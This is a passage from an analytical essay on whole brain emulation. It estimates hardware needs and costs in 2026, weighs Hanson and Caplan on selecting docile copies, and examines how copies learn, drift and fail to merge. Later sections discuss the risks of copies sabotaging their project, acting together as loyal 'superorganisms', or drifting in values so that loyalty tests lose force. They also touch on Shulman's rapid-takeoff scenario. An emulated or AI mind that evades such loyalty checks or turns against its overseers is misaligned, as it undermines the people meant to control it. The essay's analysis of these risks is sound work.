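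Hanson and Caplan both accept that a competitive market would select the people, tweaks and training that produce the most per minute of an emulation's experience. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson replied that the best evidence therefore comes from the most productive people alive, and that the ones he knows are nothing like robots. He also argued, in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan on Age of Em*, that threats of pain seem to help only with the most routine physical labour, and that employers who need creativity, careful thought or initiative mostly use other incentives. Caplan's counterexample was Stalin's nuclear scientists, who built a bomb while fearing execution if they failed. This shows that people can do first-rate physics under threat, but not that the threat improved their work.

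Hanson then reviewed the economics of slavery in *The Future of Slavery* on Overcoming Bias. Owners used pain to control every action mainly in simple work, such as rowing galleys or picking cotton. In complex jobs, slaves often kept some discretion and even some income. He found no data on what buyers paid for docility, but prices in the American South were higher for slaves with artisan skills and for those guaranteed not to run away. The premium for that guarantee gives Caplan's view a little support. In personality research, docility correlates most strongly with neuroticism, and also with agreeableness and low openness to new ideas. Of these, only agreeableness seems to help in most modern jobs.

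Caplan's fourth step is weak for research. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, pointed out that test copies reveal true ability only if tasks are fairly uniform. A few dozen trial copies of a contract lawyer would show how many contracts she can draft in a day. But if a few dozen copies of a physicist all went a year without solving a problem, the owner would not know whether they were slacking or the problem was hard.

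Hanson has the better case on skilled work, but under his assumptions buyers could still select somewhat for obedience. With the spread of productivity he assumes, about a dozen of 10 billion people would be within 10 percent of the most productive person, and about 250 within 20 percent. A firm that valued obedience at a fifth of a worker's output could choose the most obedient of those 250 and be no worse off. Its staff would be more compliant than the workers Hanson describes, but still among the most able people in the world.

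### Good workers and original scientists

Most of the traits on Hanson's list describe someone who does an assigned job well. A scientist also has to find the problem, and some habits that help with this look like faults in an employee. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, predicted in his review of Hanson's book that firms would use drugs and tweaks to produce emulations who think only about their current task. Hanson replied in Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em* that a wandering mind takes time from the current task but helps people notice hidden problems and opportunities. He added that breaks raise output even among well-motivated workers. A firm that removed these habits would probably make its physicists worse, even if it improved its contract lawyers.

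Openness may separate the two kinds of work most clearly. Hanson notes that the effect of openness on productivity depends on the job, and docile people tend to be less open. A buyer who selects for docility would therefore unintentionally select against the people most likely to try a strange idea.

Research directors would also want more variation in output than most employers. Hanson expects buyers to want little variation among workers but a lot among trainees, since they can copy the trainee who turns out best and drop the others. Research resembles training because, if a project needs only one breakthrough, 99 failures matter little. An erratic physicist may therefore be more useful than a steady one with the same average output.

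Hanson expects most innovation to keep coming from the many small improvements people make while working. When Caplan went through sample pages of the book for Econlib, he wondered why this would continue if the innovators were all copies of a few people. Hanson wrote that he had no idea what Caplan was thinking. But the question is fair, since Hanson himself had suspected in 1994 that copies might think too narrowly for creative work.

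Preferring obedient people would also sacrifice more ability in research, where ability varies more. If half of the physicists' recorded advantage carried over, σ would be about 0.43. Judged by their records, only about ten of the 15 million publishing scientists would then come within 20 percent of the best, and it is possible that none of those ten would be docile.

### What could keep a few clans from taking over

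One person's refusal would change little, since by Hanson's figures the next-best candidate is only 3 percent behind the best. Widespread refusal would matter more, and people would have a strong reason to refuse the first scans, which are fatal. Hanson points out in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status* that the originals must either consent or be killed against their will. He expects volunteers with high incomes, at the peak of their careers, who would hardly agree to slavery. But even on good terms, they would be giving up a great deal. If one scientist in 1,000 volunteered, and willingness were unrelated to ability, the best volunteer would be a little over half as productive as the best scientist alive.

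Consent to being scanned also does not protect the copies permanently. Hanson concedes that if slavery became legal, copies of a single enslaved emulation could fill every slave job. He relies instead on low wages to protect them, because an owner would have little profit to take.

A law could limit the number of copies per person, but any country without the limit could undersell the rest. Hanson thinks such a limit would hold only with strong global coordination and surveillance that is hard to manage. A limit on research emulations might be easier to enforce in the early years, when they need so much hardware that inspectors would have few buildings to watch.

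Clans might themselves restrict copying. Hanson suggested in 1994 that some would decide centrally how many copies to make and charge well above the running cost, as software companies do, to recover what they had spent on training. In the 2012 talk, he said these licence fees would be kept down by people who make themselves "open source", letting anyone who pays for the hardware run them, with a few restrictions. Everyone else could then charge only for being better than the free alternative.

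Fear of theft would make many emulations reluctant to travel over networks or run on strangers' machines. A thief who got hold of one copy could make millions more, torture them into working, and sell their labour in competition with the original clan. Precautions against theft would slow the spread of the best clans, and an open-source rival with nothing to protect might gain market share. A successful theft would instead put even more copies of the same few people to work, under different owners.

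The demand for variety seems a stronger limit. Hanson expects teams to mix thinking styles and mostly avoid having two copies of the same person, partly because it would be awkward. A team of ten would then need ten originals, even if 1,000 identical teams were at work. He also says that only large clans can supply mass labour markets, while small clans would more often serve niche markets. Research has many niches, so it may support more clans per worker than contract law does.

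Loyalty could matter most at the start, when no competitors could take advantage of a poor choice. In a mailing-list message, Hanson (2000) expected most of the first emulations to be corporate projects, with an advantage in filling jobs before anyone else could. A firm or government in that position may prefer to copy someone it already trusts rather than the best physicist in the world, especially if it worries about sabotage or about copies acting together as one of Shulman's superorganisms.

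That choice would make the copies less productive, but to a bearable degree. Suppose a national laboratory considers only its own 5,000 scientists, who are no better on average than scientists elsewhere. With the same σ of 0.43, its best candidate would be about half as productive as the best in the world, but would still do the work of about four average researchers.

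## How many emulations the first hardware could run

The number of emulations a project can run at human speed is the hardware it controls divided by the hardware one emulation needs. With 100,000 suitable chips, it could run five copies if each needed 20,000 chips, or 100 if each needed 1,000. It could run more by slowing them down, since, as Sandberg points out, a slower emulation needs proportionally less computing power, but this would not increase the total amount of thinking they do per day.

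The available hardware is easier to estimate than the hardware each emulation would need. The AI 2027 forecast extrapolates from chip production and puts the world's AI hardware at the end of 2026 at about 40 million H100 equivalents (the H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip). A single project would have far fewer. Colossus, xAI's cluster, had 100,000 H100s when Zanichelli and colleagues described it in 2025. The hardware needed per emulation is uncertain by many orders of magnitude because nobody knows how much biological detail a working model requires.

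### How much detail a brain model needs

In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom ranked brain models from coarse to fine and estimated the computing power and memory each would need to run in real time. The table shows four of their levels. The last two columns show the total capacity of 40 million H100s divided by these requirements, assuming each chip performs 67 trillion arithmetic operations per second and has 80 gigabytes of memory.

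| What the model tracks | Operations per second | Memory (terabytes) | Copies the arithmetic allows | Copies the memory allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 | 2.7 million | 64,000 |
| Each neuron's spikes | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 | 2,700 | 400 |
| Voltages and currents inside each neuron | 10²² | 10,000 | 0.3 | 320 |
| Concentrations of chemicals as well | 10²⁵ | 1 million | 0.0003 | 3 |

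An emulation needs both arithmetic and memory, so the smaller number in each row is the limit. The world's AI chips could run 64,000 copies if modelling average activity were enough, but not even one at human speed if the model had to follow the currents inside each neuron.

Sandberg and Bostrom also polled the experts at their workshop. Most expected emulation to work at one of the three finer levels in the table, across which the computation required grows ten-million-fold. Two thought the first emulations might need still more detail, down to the states of individual proteins. The roadmap includes this possibility because engineers would not know at first which details they could safely leave out. The first hardware might therefore run fewer copies than the same machines could a few years later.

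Zanichelli and colleagues worked out two more specific cases. In the simpler one, a neuron is a leaky store of electric charge that fires when the charge reaches a threshold. In the "moderately complex" one, each neuron has five connected compartments with their own ion channels, and its synapses weaken with use and then recover. Emulating a human brain in the second case would take about 10¹⁹ operations per second, a thousandth of the roadmap's figure for the same kind of biology. The figures differ mainly because the roadmap allowed about ten thousand compartments per neuron instead of five.

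An emulation could need more computation than either case assumes. Zanichelli and colleagues say that a highly detailed model might need hundreds of compartments per neuron. Both cases also leave out long-term learning, so even the moderately complex one understates what a copied physicist would require.

### Storing and moving the brain's state

Estimates based on operation counts assume that the chips always have data to work on. A conventional brain simulation advances in 0.1-millisecond steps. At each step, every chip reads the state of its neurons and synapses from memory, updates it, and sends any new spikes to the chips that hold the receiving neurons. No chip can start the next step until the others have finished. Neurons have about 2,000 synapses on average, many of them with neurons stored on other chips, so a fast processor may spend most of its time waiting.

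The mismatch has grown over time. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak processing speed has roughly tripled every two years, while memory reading speed has grown by a factor of 1.6 and the speed of links between chips by 1.4. Over a decade, those rates multiply processing speed by about 240, memory speed by 10 and link speed by 5. Memory capacity has lagged too. El Capitan, a leading American supercomputer, has about 42,400 times the processing power of Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004, but only 540 times the memory.

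One human-scale simulation from 2024 ran at about 1/120 of real time on 14,000 graphics chips, even though its neurons were much simpler than an emulation would probably need. At that speed, a copied physicist would take four months to live through one day. Because links between distant chips are slow, an emulation would need thousands of chips in one place, with fast connections, rather than spare chips scattered around the world. The number of emulations calculated from all the world's chips is therefore an upper limit on how many anyone could run.

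Engineers can avoid much of the computation by updating a synapse only when a spike arrives, which is called event-driven simulation. Most neurons fire only a few times per second, so a program that updates every synapse 10,000 times per second mostly recalculates values that have barely changed. Zanichelli and colleagues think event-driven methods could cut the arithmetic by a few orders of magnitude. They add that detailed neuron models are hard to adapt because their voltages change continuously, and that tracking events adds back some of the computation.

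### An estimate for 2026

The most detailed public version of this calculation is in a 2026 forum post on whether emulation will matter for the AI transition. PulseAugur's *Whole brain emulation unlikely to aid AI transition, study finds* lists the post's author as djbinder, a username on the forum LessWrong. The estimate is rough and was made with help from the AI model Claude, which wrote most of the post's appendices, including the one with the hardware calculation.

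The calculation starts from the moderately complex case and goes through these steps:

1. **Arithmetic.** Updating 170 trillion synapses at 80,000 operations per second each takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, and the neurons add only 2 percent. An H100 manages 67 trillion per second on this kind of work, because its fastest circuits are only good for multiplying large matrices. The arithmetic alone would occupy 209,000 chips.
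2. **Reading memory.** Each synapse takes up 16 bytes, and the program reads all of them 10,000 times per second. At an H100's reading speed, this would take about 9 million chips. Even if a clever layout of the data cut that to a tenth, it would still take 900,000.
3. **Learning.** Adding long-term changes in the synapses roughly doubles both the arithmetic and the memory.
4. **Event-driven updates.** These cut the total arithmetic by a factor of 10 to 50 and the reading by much more.
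5. **Lower precision.** Storing most numbers with fewer digits doubles the speed of each chip and shrinks the memory by about a third.

After these savings, the arithmetic needs only about 5,000 chips, but storing the brain's state of about 3.5 petabytes takes roughly 40,000 chips with 80 gigabytes each. AI chips are a poor match for this work because most of their processing power would sit idle. A machine with eight times as much memory per processor could do the job with about 5,000 processors, if it could also move the data fast enough.

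The last way to reduce the number of chips is to delete weak synapses. Removing a moderate share lowers the requirement to djbinder's central figure of 20,000 chips, and removing most of them lowers it to 10,000. Nobody has tested this on a detailed brain model. It would also be risky for a project that wants to copy one particular physicist, since some of what she knows may depend on weak connections. The figure without pruning, 40,000 chips, seems a safer guide to the first emulations.

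Moving data may also remain a bigger problem than djbinder allows. At one spike per neuron per second, the unpruned event-driven version still moves about 11 petabytes per second. djbinder estimates that such scattered reads and writes reach only 10 to 30 percent of a chip's top memory speed, so moving the data would take 12,000 to 36,000 chips. If neurons averaged three spikes per second, it would take 36,000 to 110,000 chips, and memory speed could again be the limit.

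At the central figure of 20,000 chips per emulation, all the world's AI hardware at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 emulations, and 1 percent of it could run 20. Those counts fall to 1,000 and 10 if each emulation needs 40,000 chips, and rise to 4,000 and 40 if each needs 10,000. Across this range, Colossus, with 100,000 chips, could run between two and ten emulations. Running all 1,000 physicists from the opening example would take half the world's AI chips at the central figure.

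Even 1 percent might be hard to get, because the project would be bidding against companies with a very profitable use for the same hardware. According to djbinder, the 20,000 chips that run one emulation could instead serve between 1,250 and 2,500 instances of a leading AI model.

### If the brain's useful computation is much smaller

A detailed brain model may do far more arithmetic than the brain's abilities require. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) estimated how much computing power would be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain. He compared estimates based on the brain's mechanisms, on artificial systems that match parts of the visual system, and on the brain's energy use. He concluded that 10¹⁵ operations per second is more likely than not enough, that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ is a plausible range, and that there is less than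 a 10 percent chance of needing more than 10²¹.

At 10¹⁵ operations per second, one emulation would need about 15 H100s. The world's 40 million H100s could run 2.7 million copies, and 1 percent of those chips could run 27,000. These counts are more than a thousand times higher than djbinder's central counts. Carlsmith's plausible range implies between 27,000 and 270 million copies worldwide. At 10²¹ operations per second, the world could run only two.

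These larger numbers probably don't apply to the first emulations. Carlsmith assumed that a machine would have all the memory and bandwidth it needed, and he warned against drawing conclusions about actual computers from his figures. Fifteen H100s have 1.2 terabytes of memory in total, or about one bit for every 18 synapses in a human brain, which is far too little to store a detailed record of one person's wiring.

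His estimate also assumes the right software, which he says may be very hard to create. Copying a physicist's brain doesn't require understanding how she thinks, but shrinking the copy a thousandfold would require at least some understanding. The project might get around this by training a compact neural network to imitate the full emulation. djbinder thinks this might work for the next few seconds of behaviour but doubts that it would capture how someone's thoughts and beliefs develop over months. The project might first have to run the full emulation for years to generate the training data. The compact network might also match only the physicist's outputs, in which case Zanichelli and colleagues would call it a simulation.

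The world's 2026 hardware, then, could probably run closer to a thousand of the first working emulations than a million. Carlsmith's figure is more useful for estimating how much room there may be for later improvement.

### Which technology arrives last

Whichever arrives last of the scan, the model and the computer determines how much spare hardware there will be.

Shulman and Sandberg's *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010) developed this point for artificial intelligence, in response to a common argument that cheap computers would soon lead to human-level AI. Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) summarises the reasoning. If hardware is the obstacle, researchers will build the first human-level system as soon as they can barely afford the machine, leaving little computing power for copies. The number of copies can then grow only as fast as the hardware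 does. If software is the obstacle, computers keep improving while researchers look for the missing ideas. Once researchers find them, the hardware can run many copies at once, a situation Sandberg calls a hardware overhang.

He applies the same reasoning to brain emulation, with neuroscience taking the place of software. If a project has had a good scan and a good model for ten years and has only been waiting for a big enough computer, it will start with one slow, expensive copy. If it has instead been waiting to learn the rules by which synapses learn, it could start thousands of copies as soon as it gets those rules right.

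Sandberg's 2014 study put rough probabilities on these cases. He generated 100,000 scenarios, randomly drawing the level of detail required, a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, the future course of computer prices, and the dates at which scanning and neuroscience would be ready. Emulation arrived once hardware, neuroscience and scanning were all ready. Hardware came last in 56 percent of the scenarios, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. The median arrival date was 2064 among the scenarios in which emulation arrived.

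He calculated how many emulations $1 million of computing could run when the first emulation arrived. When hardware came last, the result was between a thousandth of an emulation and one, because the project could only just afford its first. When scanning or neuroscience came last, the results clustered below 1,000, but the top quarter reached several billion or more, and the top tenth reached at least 10¹⁶. At 1,000 emulations per million dollars, a project with $1 billion to spend on computing could start with a million copies. Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take the most extreme cases, which combine an unexpectedly simple brain with a late breakthrough.

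The percentages depend heavily on his assumptions. With older data on computer prices, hardware came last in only 32 percent of scenarios and neuroscience in 51 percent. With a steady exponential trend, which left out the faster progress after 2000, hardware nearly always came last, the median date moved to 2115, and there was little spare capacity.

The amount of warning would also depend on which technology came last. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a mouse brain has about a thousandth as many synapses as a human brain, and that the hardware to emulate a mouse would arrive 11 to 19 years before the hardware to emulate a human. If hardware came last, people would probably see working mouse emulations long before the first human one. If neuroscience came last, the breakthrough could come suddenly, after decades of little apparent progress. If scanning came last, Sandberg thought that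 a few scanned brains might serve as templates for many emulations. The copies would then come from very few people, even without the competition that Hanson describes.

Given the evidence since 2014, scanning or modelling looks more likely to come last than Sandberg's main result suggests. If djbinder's estimate is roughly right, Colossus could already hold a human emulation, while biologists have not fully mapped even a mouse brain and don't know how to model long-term learning. Hardware could still come last if emulation needs the roadmap's finer levels of detail. Sandberg centred his scenarios on detailed electrical models, which the roadmap estimates would need 10²² operations per second, and this helps explain why hardware so often came last in them.

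In 2010 Sandberg suggested speeding up scanning and neuroscience so that emulation would arrive while hardware was still scarce. It may be largely too late for that with a moderately detailed model, because computers are already big enough. But faster neuroscience would still leave less time for spare hardware to build up.

### Wage parity

Even with enough chips for 2,000 copies, people might not pay to run them. At $2 per hour to rent an H100, an emulation costs $40,000 per hour on djbinder's central estimate, compared with about $200 per hour for a senior knowledge worker. djbinder concludes that an emulation would cost between 40 and 200 times as much as the same human labour. The ratio is 200 at human speed, or 100 to 400 over the full range of chip counts. The figure of 40 assumes that the emulation runs at five times human speed, which is about the fastest djbinder thinks today's links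 would allow.

The real ratio could be higher, because an employer pays a human researcher only for working hours, while an emulation that needs sleep would also occupy its hardware at night. Running one emulation around the clock for a year would cost about $350 million, and 1,000 would cost $350 billion.

A copy of an exceptional researcher would be worth more than a copy of an average one, but still less than it costs to run. If it does the work of 3 to 10 average researchers who cost $200 per hour each, it is worth $600 to $2,000 per hour, but it would cost 20 to 67 times that much to run. The wage collapse that Hanson described to Gizmodo could not begin at such prices. A government might still pay them for skills it could not hire at any wage. Twenty copies would cost about $7 billion a year.

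Carl Shulman's 2008 guest post, *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, starts from Hanson's suggestion that a project would begin selling emulations once they cost substantially less than the wages of some profession. Shulman argued that by then, running another copy of one of the project's own engineers would be cheaper than hiring anyone. If a government gave the project a large share of the country's server farms, many millions of copies could start work immediately at human speed.

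The next table puts the two scenarios on the same scale, using the 2026 chip stock and the $2 rental price throughout.

| Case | Chips per emulation | Cost per hour | Copies on all AI chips | Copies on 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| djbinder, high estimate | 40,000 | $80,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| djbinder, central estimate | 20,000 | $40,000 | 2,000 | 20 |
| djbinder, low estimate | 10,000 | $20,000 | 4,000 | 40 |
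| Wage parity at $200 per hour | 100 | $200 | 400,000 | 4,000 |
| Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ operations per second | 15 | $30 | 2.7 million | 27,000 |

A 200-fold fall in cost from the central estimate would bring emulations to wage parity, but that still wouldn't be enough for Shulman's scenario. Renting all 40 million chips would cost $80 million per hour, which would pay for 400,000 copies at $200 per hour each. To run 5 million copies on half the world's chips, each copy could use only four chips, at a cost of $8 per hour. That is 5,000 times cheaper than the central estimate and 25 times cheaper than the human wage. Shulman's scenario therefore requires either emulations that cost far less than human workers or a much larger stock of hardware.

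Savings could come from cheaper memory, more efficient software (some of it perhaps written by the copies), or a discovery that emulating a brain requires less detail than assumed. In a passage Shulman quotes, Hanson expected engineers to find several orders of magnitude of savings easily, after which progress would get much harder. The 2026 estimate already includes some of the obvious savings, such as event-driven updates.

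Falling memory prices alone might close much of the gap. Memory in leading supercomputers grew 540-fold in the two decades between the Earth Simulator and El Capitan, or about tenfold every seven years. If the price of holding a brain in memory fell at that rate, it would fall 200-fold in about 17 years and 5,000-fold in about 27. The 200-fold fall would bring wage parity in the early 2040s, a little before the late 2040s, Schons's optimistic date for the first human emulation. This extrapolation is fragile because it rests on only two machines, and it assumes that they cost about the same and that demand from AI companies does not keep memory expensive.

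Shulman's scenario and the 2026 estimate may therefore both be roughly right, but for different dates. If the first emulation worked in 2028, after AI had sped up the neuroscience, it would cost at least a hundred times as much as a human researcher, and a project with 1 percent of the world's AI chips could run a few dozen copies. If the first one worked in 2048 instead, and memory had kept getting cheaper at the same rate, running it for an hour would cost about $40. The same spending on hardware would then support about 2 million copies worldwide, and a project with 1 percent of that hardware could start with 20,000.

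## How copies learn, drift apart and fail to merge

Hardware limits how many copies can start work, but how useful they are a year or ten years later depends on how they learn. What a copy learns after the save stays with that copy, because nobody knows how to add one brain's new learning to another's.

### Training one emulation and copying it

Training one emulation and then copying it many times saves running time as well as money. Suppose the laboratory's emulated physicist takes five years to learn protein chemistry. If the laboratory then makes N copies of her, the training takes up 5/N years of running time per copy.

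| Copies | Training years if each learns separately | Training years if one learns first | Share per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 years |
| 20 | 100 | 5 | 3 months |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 5 | About 2 days |

The saving in hardware is smaller than it looks in the table. If each copy trained separately for five years and then worked for ten, training would take up a third of its running time, so training only one copy can cut the total hardware cost by at most a third. The larger benefit is that training that would never be worthwhile for a single worker can be worthwhile when many copies share it. A thousand copies working for ten years do 10,000 years of work, so five years of training makes up for the time it takes if it raises their output by 0.05%.

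Copying doesn't shorten the training itself, though: at human speed, five years of training takes five calendar years. A project could use that time to train ten copies in ten different professions, using 50 years of running time in total, and then make 100 copies of each. That group would begin to have the breadth that Bostrom's definition of a collective superintelligence requires and that 1,000 identical physicists lack. It is unclear, however, how good a lawyer or surgeon a physicist could become.

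Preparation for a single project works the same way. In the *Introduction* to *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes one emulation planning a task and then splitting into many copies who carry out the plan. The copies don't need a briefing because each remembers making the plan.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, proposed teaching thousands or millions of copies by different methods, testing them, using the best performers as templates for the next generation, and deleting the rest to free their hardware. If results followed a bell curve, the best of 1,000 trainees would be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. The best of 20, about as many as 1 percent of the world's AI chips could run in 2026, would be about 1.9 above it. The standard deviation would probably be small, since the trainees all start as the same person.

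### Why later learning stays private

Suppose the laboratory sets one copy to work on superconductors and another on turbulence. Both begin with the same 170 trillion synapses. As each copy works, the emulation's plasticity rules, which govern how connections change with use, strengthen some synapses, weaken others, and add or remove a few. After a year, an engineer could compare each copy with the saved state and list every change exactly. The laboratory could then apply both lists to one brain, hoping to produce a physicist who knows both subjects.

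No known method makes this work. Each memory depends on many synapses, which also take part in many other memories. If the first copy's work strengthened a synapse and the second's weakened it by the same amount, adding the changes cancels both. A change that helped one brain may also harm the other, because its effect depends on neighbouring synapses that now differ. And the engineer can't pick out the changes that store the turbulence results, because nobody can yet read such a memory from a list of synapses.

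In his 2012 talk, Hanson assumed that people could not merge two emulations that had diverged or combine parts of different ones. He treated each emulation as a "big opaque black box" that people could run or not run. He made this assumption only for an early era, and partly to keep his analysis simple.

In a year, 1,000 copies gain 1,000 researcher-years of experience, but each copy has only one of those years. It can learn about the other 999 only through speech, writing and demonstration. If each copy wrote up its year in 5,000 words, the reports would total about 5 million words, and a copy reading 250 words a minute would need 333 hours to read them all, or about 42 eight-hour days. If every copy did this, they would spend roughly a sixth of their working year reading, and each would still know only about ten pages' worth of any other copy's year.

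Copies would communicate better than strangers, at least at first. They share a vocabulary and every example they met before the save, so mentioning an old failed calculation might replace a page of explanation. Hanson also suggests that emulations could read one another's surface thoughts by putting matching brain areas into matching states, which should be easiest between copies. This would convey what a colleague is thinking at that moment, but to remember it a month later, the receiving copy would still have to change its own synapses, which takes as long as any other learning.

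Some results survive the end of the copy that produced them. In an example from Hanson's talk, a software developer designs the main modules of a large program and then splits into copies, who design one module each and split again. As the parts start working, most of the copies end and one stays to test the larger system, until a single developer remains "who wrote the whole system", though he remembers writing only a small part of it. This works because the result is in the code, and because the developer settled how the modules would fit together before he split. Copies could hand back a proof or a dataset in the same way, but mostly not a feel for which approaches look promising and then waste a year, which is much of what makes an experienced researcher better than a new one.

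Statistics might also let copies share a little more of what they learn. Hanson expects clans to coach their members using records of what happened to similar copies. A copy wondering whether to abandon an approach could look up how 200 others fared after abandoning it. He adds that teams may develop their own cultures, which would make such advice less useful.

### Spurs and fresh starts

If what a copy learns won't be shared with other copies, a project may prefer to discard it. Hanson calls a copy a spur if it does a task of a few hours and then ends or retires to a much slower speed. In the *Introduction*, he expects most emulations at any given time to be spurs. He thinks they would ask themselves "Do I want to remember this?" rather than whether to die.

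Hanson estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, presumably mostly by avoiding time spent on sleep and leisure. An emulation that works ten hours a day occupies its hardware for 24 hours, while a spur that starts rested in the morning and ends in the evening occupies it for ten, so costs fall by a factor of 2.4. If running an emulation for an hour costs $40,000, the central estimate for 2026, spurs would reduce the cost of an hour's work from $96,000 to $40,000.

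In exchange, the project gives up whatever the spurs would have learned. Hanson imagines a plumber who splits into 1,000 copies each day. Each copy does two hours of plumbing, and then all but one end. Together they work 2,000 hours, but the plumber remembers only two of them, followed by a day of leisure. This may work well for a plumber whose jobs are much alike, and for some of a physicist's work, such as checking a derivation or searching the literature. Forgetting can also be useful. A spur could read a rival's confidential draft, report only whether the argument holds, and end without leaking anything else.

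Shulman proposes choosing the starting point more carefully. People's output varies a lot with tiredness, distraction and boredom, so a project could save an emulation's state regularly and find when she worked best. For each short task, it would start a copy from that peak state and delete the copy when the task was done. If the task needed background that took longer to learn than the peak lasted, one copy would learn it first, and the project would save a new state to copy from. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. Part of that gain is time saved on sleep, so multiplying it by Hanson's factor of two or three would count that time twice.

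Few research problems can be solved in an hour or even a day, so each morning's spur may have to read notes on what earlier spurs did. Once the reading takes about six hours of a ten-hour day, the spur does no more useful work per hour of hardware than an emulation that sleeps at night and remembers yesterday. Saving a spur's state after it has read the notes lets one batch of copies start without repeating the reading, but some emulation has to keep learning for later batches to start up to date.

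A project with enough hardware for 1,000 copies therefore has to choose how much learning to keep. The table compares three policies after a year, not counting anything the copies wrote down.

| Policy | New experience the group keeps | Most that any copy has | Time since the copies were identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every copy continues | 1,000 years | 1 year | 1 year |
| One copy continues, and the others restart from it each morning | 1 year | 1 year | 1 day |
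| All restart from the same saved state each morning | None | 1 day | 1 day |

Resetting keeps the copies fresh and alike but discards what they learned. A laboratory would probably mix the policies. With 100 continuing copies and nine spurs for each, it would keep 100 years of experience, spread over 100 minds, and have plenty of rested spurs for routine work. But no mixture gives any copy more than one year of new experience per year.

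### Whether emulated minds wear out

Copies that run for long enough may stop learning well. Hanson expects emulated minds to become inflexible with experience, so that within a few subjective centuries they can no longer compete with younger ones and have to retire. In the *Introduction*, he puts the age of peak productivity somewhere between 50 and a few centuries. He had raised the possibility of such inflexibility in 1994, suggesting that owners might respond by investing in training only up to some critical age and keeping backups from before it.

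The argument rests on analogy. In the blog post *Why Does Software Rot?*, Hanson proposes that systems which adapt to one context become more fragile and harder to adapt to another, and he sees this in brains, software, product designs and species. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire had objected that some heavily modified software is very adaptable. Linus Torvalds wrote Linux for one type of personal computer, and after decades of changes it runs much of the internet and underlies Android phones. Hanson replied that such systems last because their core design stays the same and still suits the problem. He argued that programmers mostly have to start again when a new environment needs a different core.

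One of the blog's readers doubted that the idea was needed to explain Max Planck's observation that new scientific theories win as their opponents die. Older scientists lose some memory, energy and health, and they have a strong incentive to defend the theories they know best.

If scientists become less flexible because their cells and blood vessels deteriorate, engineers could leave the deterioration out of the model, and an emulation might stay flexible far longer than a person. If decades of learning have instead fitted their brains to one way of thinking, every copy will inherit the inflexibility along with the expertise. At human speed, though, an emulation of a 50-year-old physicist might take a century or more to reach Hanson's limit, and the project could always restart her from an earlier save.

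### Drift in skills, opinions and values

Copies that keep running also grow apart. Drift in skill is mostly useful to a laboratory, because after a few years the copy who studied superconductors and the copy who studied turbulence are different specialists. Drift in opinion should help research too, because copies who no longer share every assumption are more likely to catch each other's mistakes. But with both kinds of drift, copies gradually lose their shared shorthand, and one copy's record becomes a poorer guide to another's choices. Hanson expects newly copied teams to form distinct cultures quickly, so copies in different teams might diverge faster than copies in the same team.

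Drift in values is more dangerous, because it undermines the reason for trusting the copies. Shulman describes how a project could establish that trust. It would put copies of a saved state through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, and observe the software directly, to get a clear picture of the person's loyalties. The findings would hold for every copy at the moment of copying, so testing, like training, takes less work per copy as numbers grow. But the findings become less reliable as the copies change. If thoroughly examining one saved state takes two weeks of running time, examining 1,000 continuing copies a year later takes 2,000 weeks, or about 38 years.

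Shulman proposes that members of a superorganism accept deletion after a limited time, before their values have changed much. This would preserve the uniform loyalty that could make such a group powerful, but whatever its members had learned would be lost. A laboratory that wants its copies to be both expert and trustworthy would instead have to examine them repeatedly.

Nobody knows how long the limit should be. Some of the drift might be harmless or even welcome, since Hanson expects older emulations to lie less and to be more trusting, agreeable and conscientious. But that is an average tendency, and some copies could still become hostile. If one in 100 of a project's 1,000 copies turned against it within a year, the project would have ten opponents who knew in detail how their colleagues think.

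A group's values can also shift without any copy changing its mind, because the project chooses which copies to copy again. *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007) discusses a broader version of this process, in which cheap copying favours people who will work for low wages and who value life even when it is hard. Hanson held that only severe limits on the number of copies per person could prevent it. Copies of one physicist would vary less, at least at first, but a laboratory that recopied its hardest-working copies every year might slowly end up with staff who cared about little besides work.

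Slightly wrong plasticity rules would cause another kind of drift, which could shift every copy's personality. Zanichelli and colleagues note that brain models still largely omit neuromodulation, in which chemicals such as dopamine alter how large groups of neurons respond and learn. A small mistake in the rules for neuromodulation could affect the whole brain every day. The physicist might seem like herself throughout the months of checking, then become slightly reckless or lose interest in physics in her second year. Comparing the copies might not reveal a mistake they all share, and the original would no longer be alive to check them against.

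Frequent resets would limit the damage, since an error has little time to build up in a day. The *Introduction* similarly suggests returning depressed or lovesick emulations to a version from before the trouble began. Hanson thinks emulations could afford to save an archive copy at least every five subjective minutes. Early projects would probably save less often, because one full save of 3.5 petabytes would fill about 175 large hard drives. If the plasticity rules were poor enough, the first emulations might be usable only as spurs, able to apply what the original knew but not to become experts in anything new.

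### Could two copies become one?

Kaj Sotala and Harri Valpola argued in *Coalescing Minds* (2012) that minds might be able to join through artificial connections between two or more brains, rather than by adding up changes to synapses. These connections might simply give people a better way to communicate, or they might go as far as fusing two minds into one, like a split-brain operation in reverse. In that operation, surgeons cut the bundle of some 200 million fibres between the two halves of the brain, after which each half can respond to things the other has not seen. The connection might run through an exocortex, an artificial extension that works with the brain as smoothly as the brain's own parts work together. Sotala and Valpola also thought that people might copy and share memories without merging permanently.

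Copies of one emulation would be good candidates for this, because engineers could link them in software, without surgery, and would know which neuron in one copy corresponds to which in the other. But linking two copies would not put two years of learning into one brain. The pair would still need twice the hardware of one copy, and a third copy who wanted their knowledge would have to join the link as well. The halves of an ordinary brain develop together from before birth, and nobody knows how long two adult minds would take to learn to use such a link. Sharing memories comes closer to what a laboratory would want, but someone would first have to work out how to translate a memory from one brain's synapses into another's.

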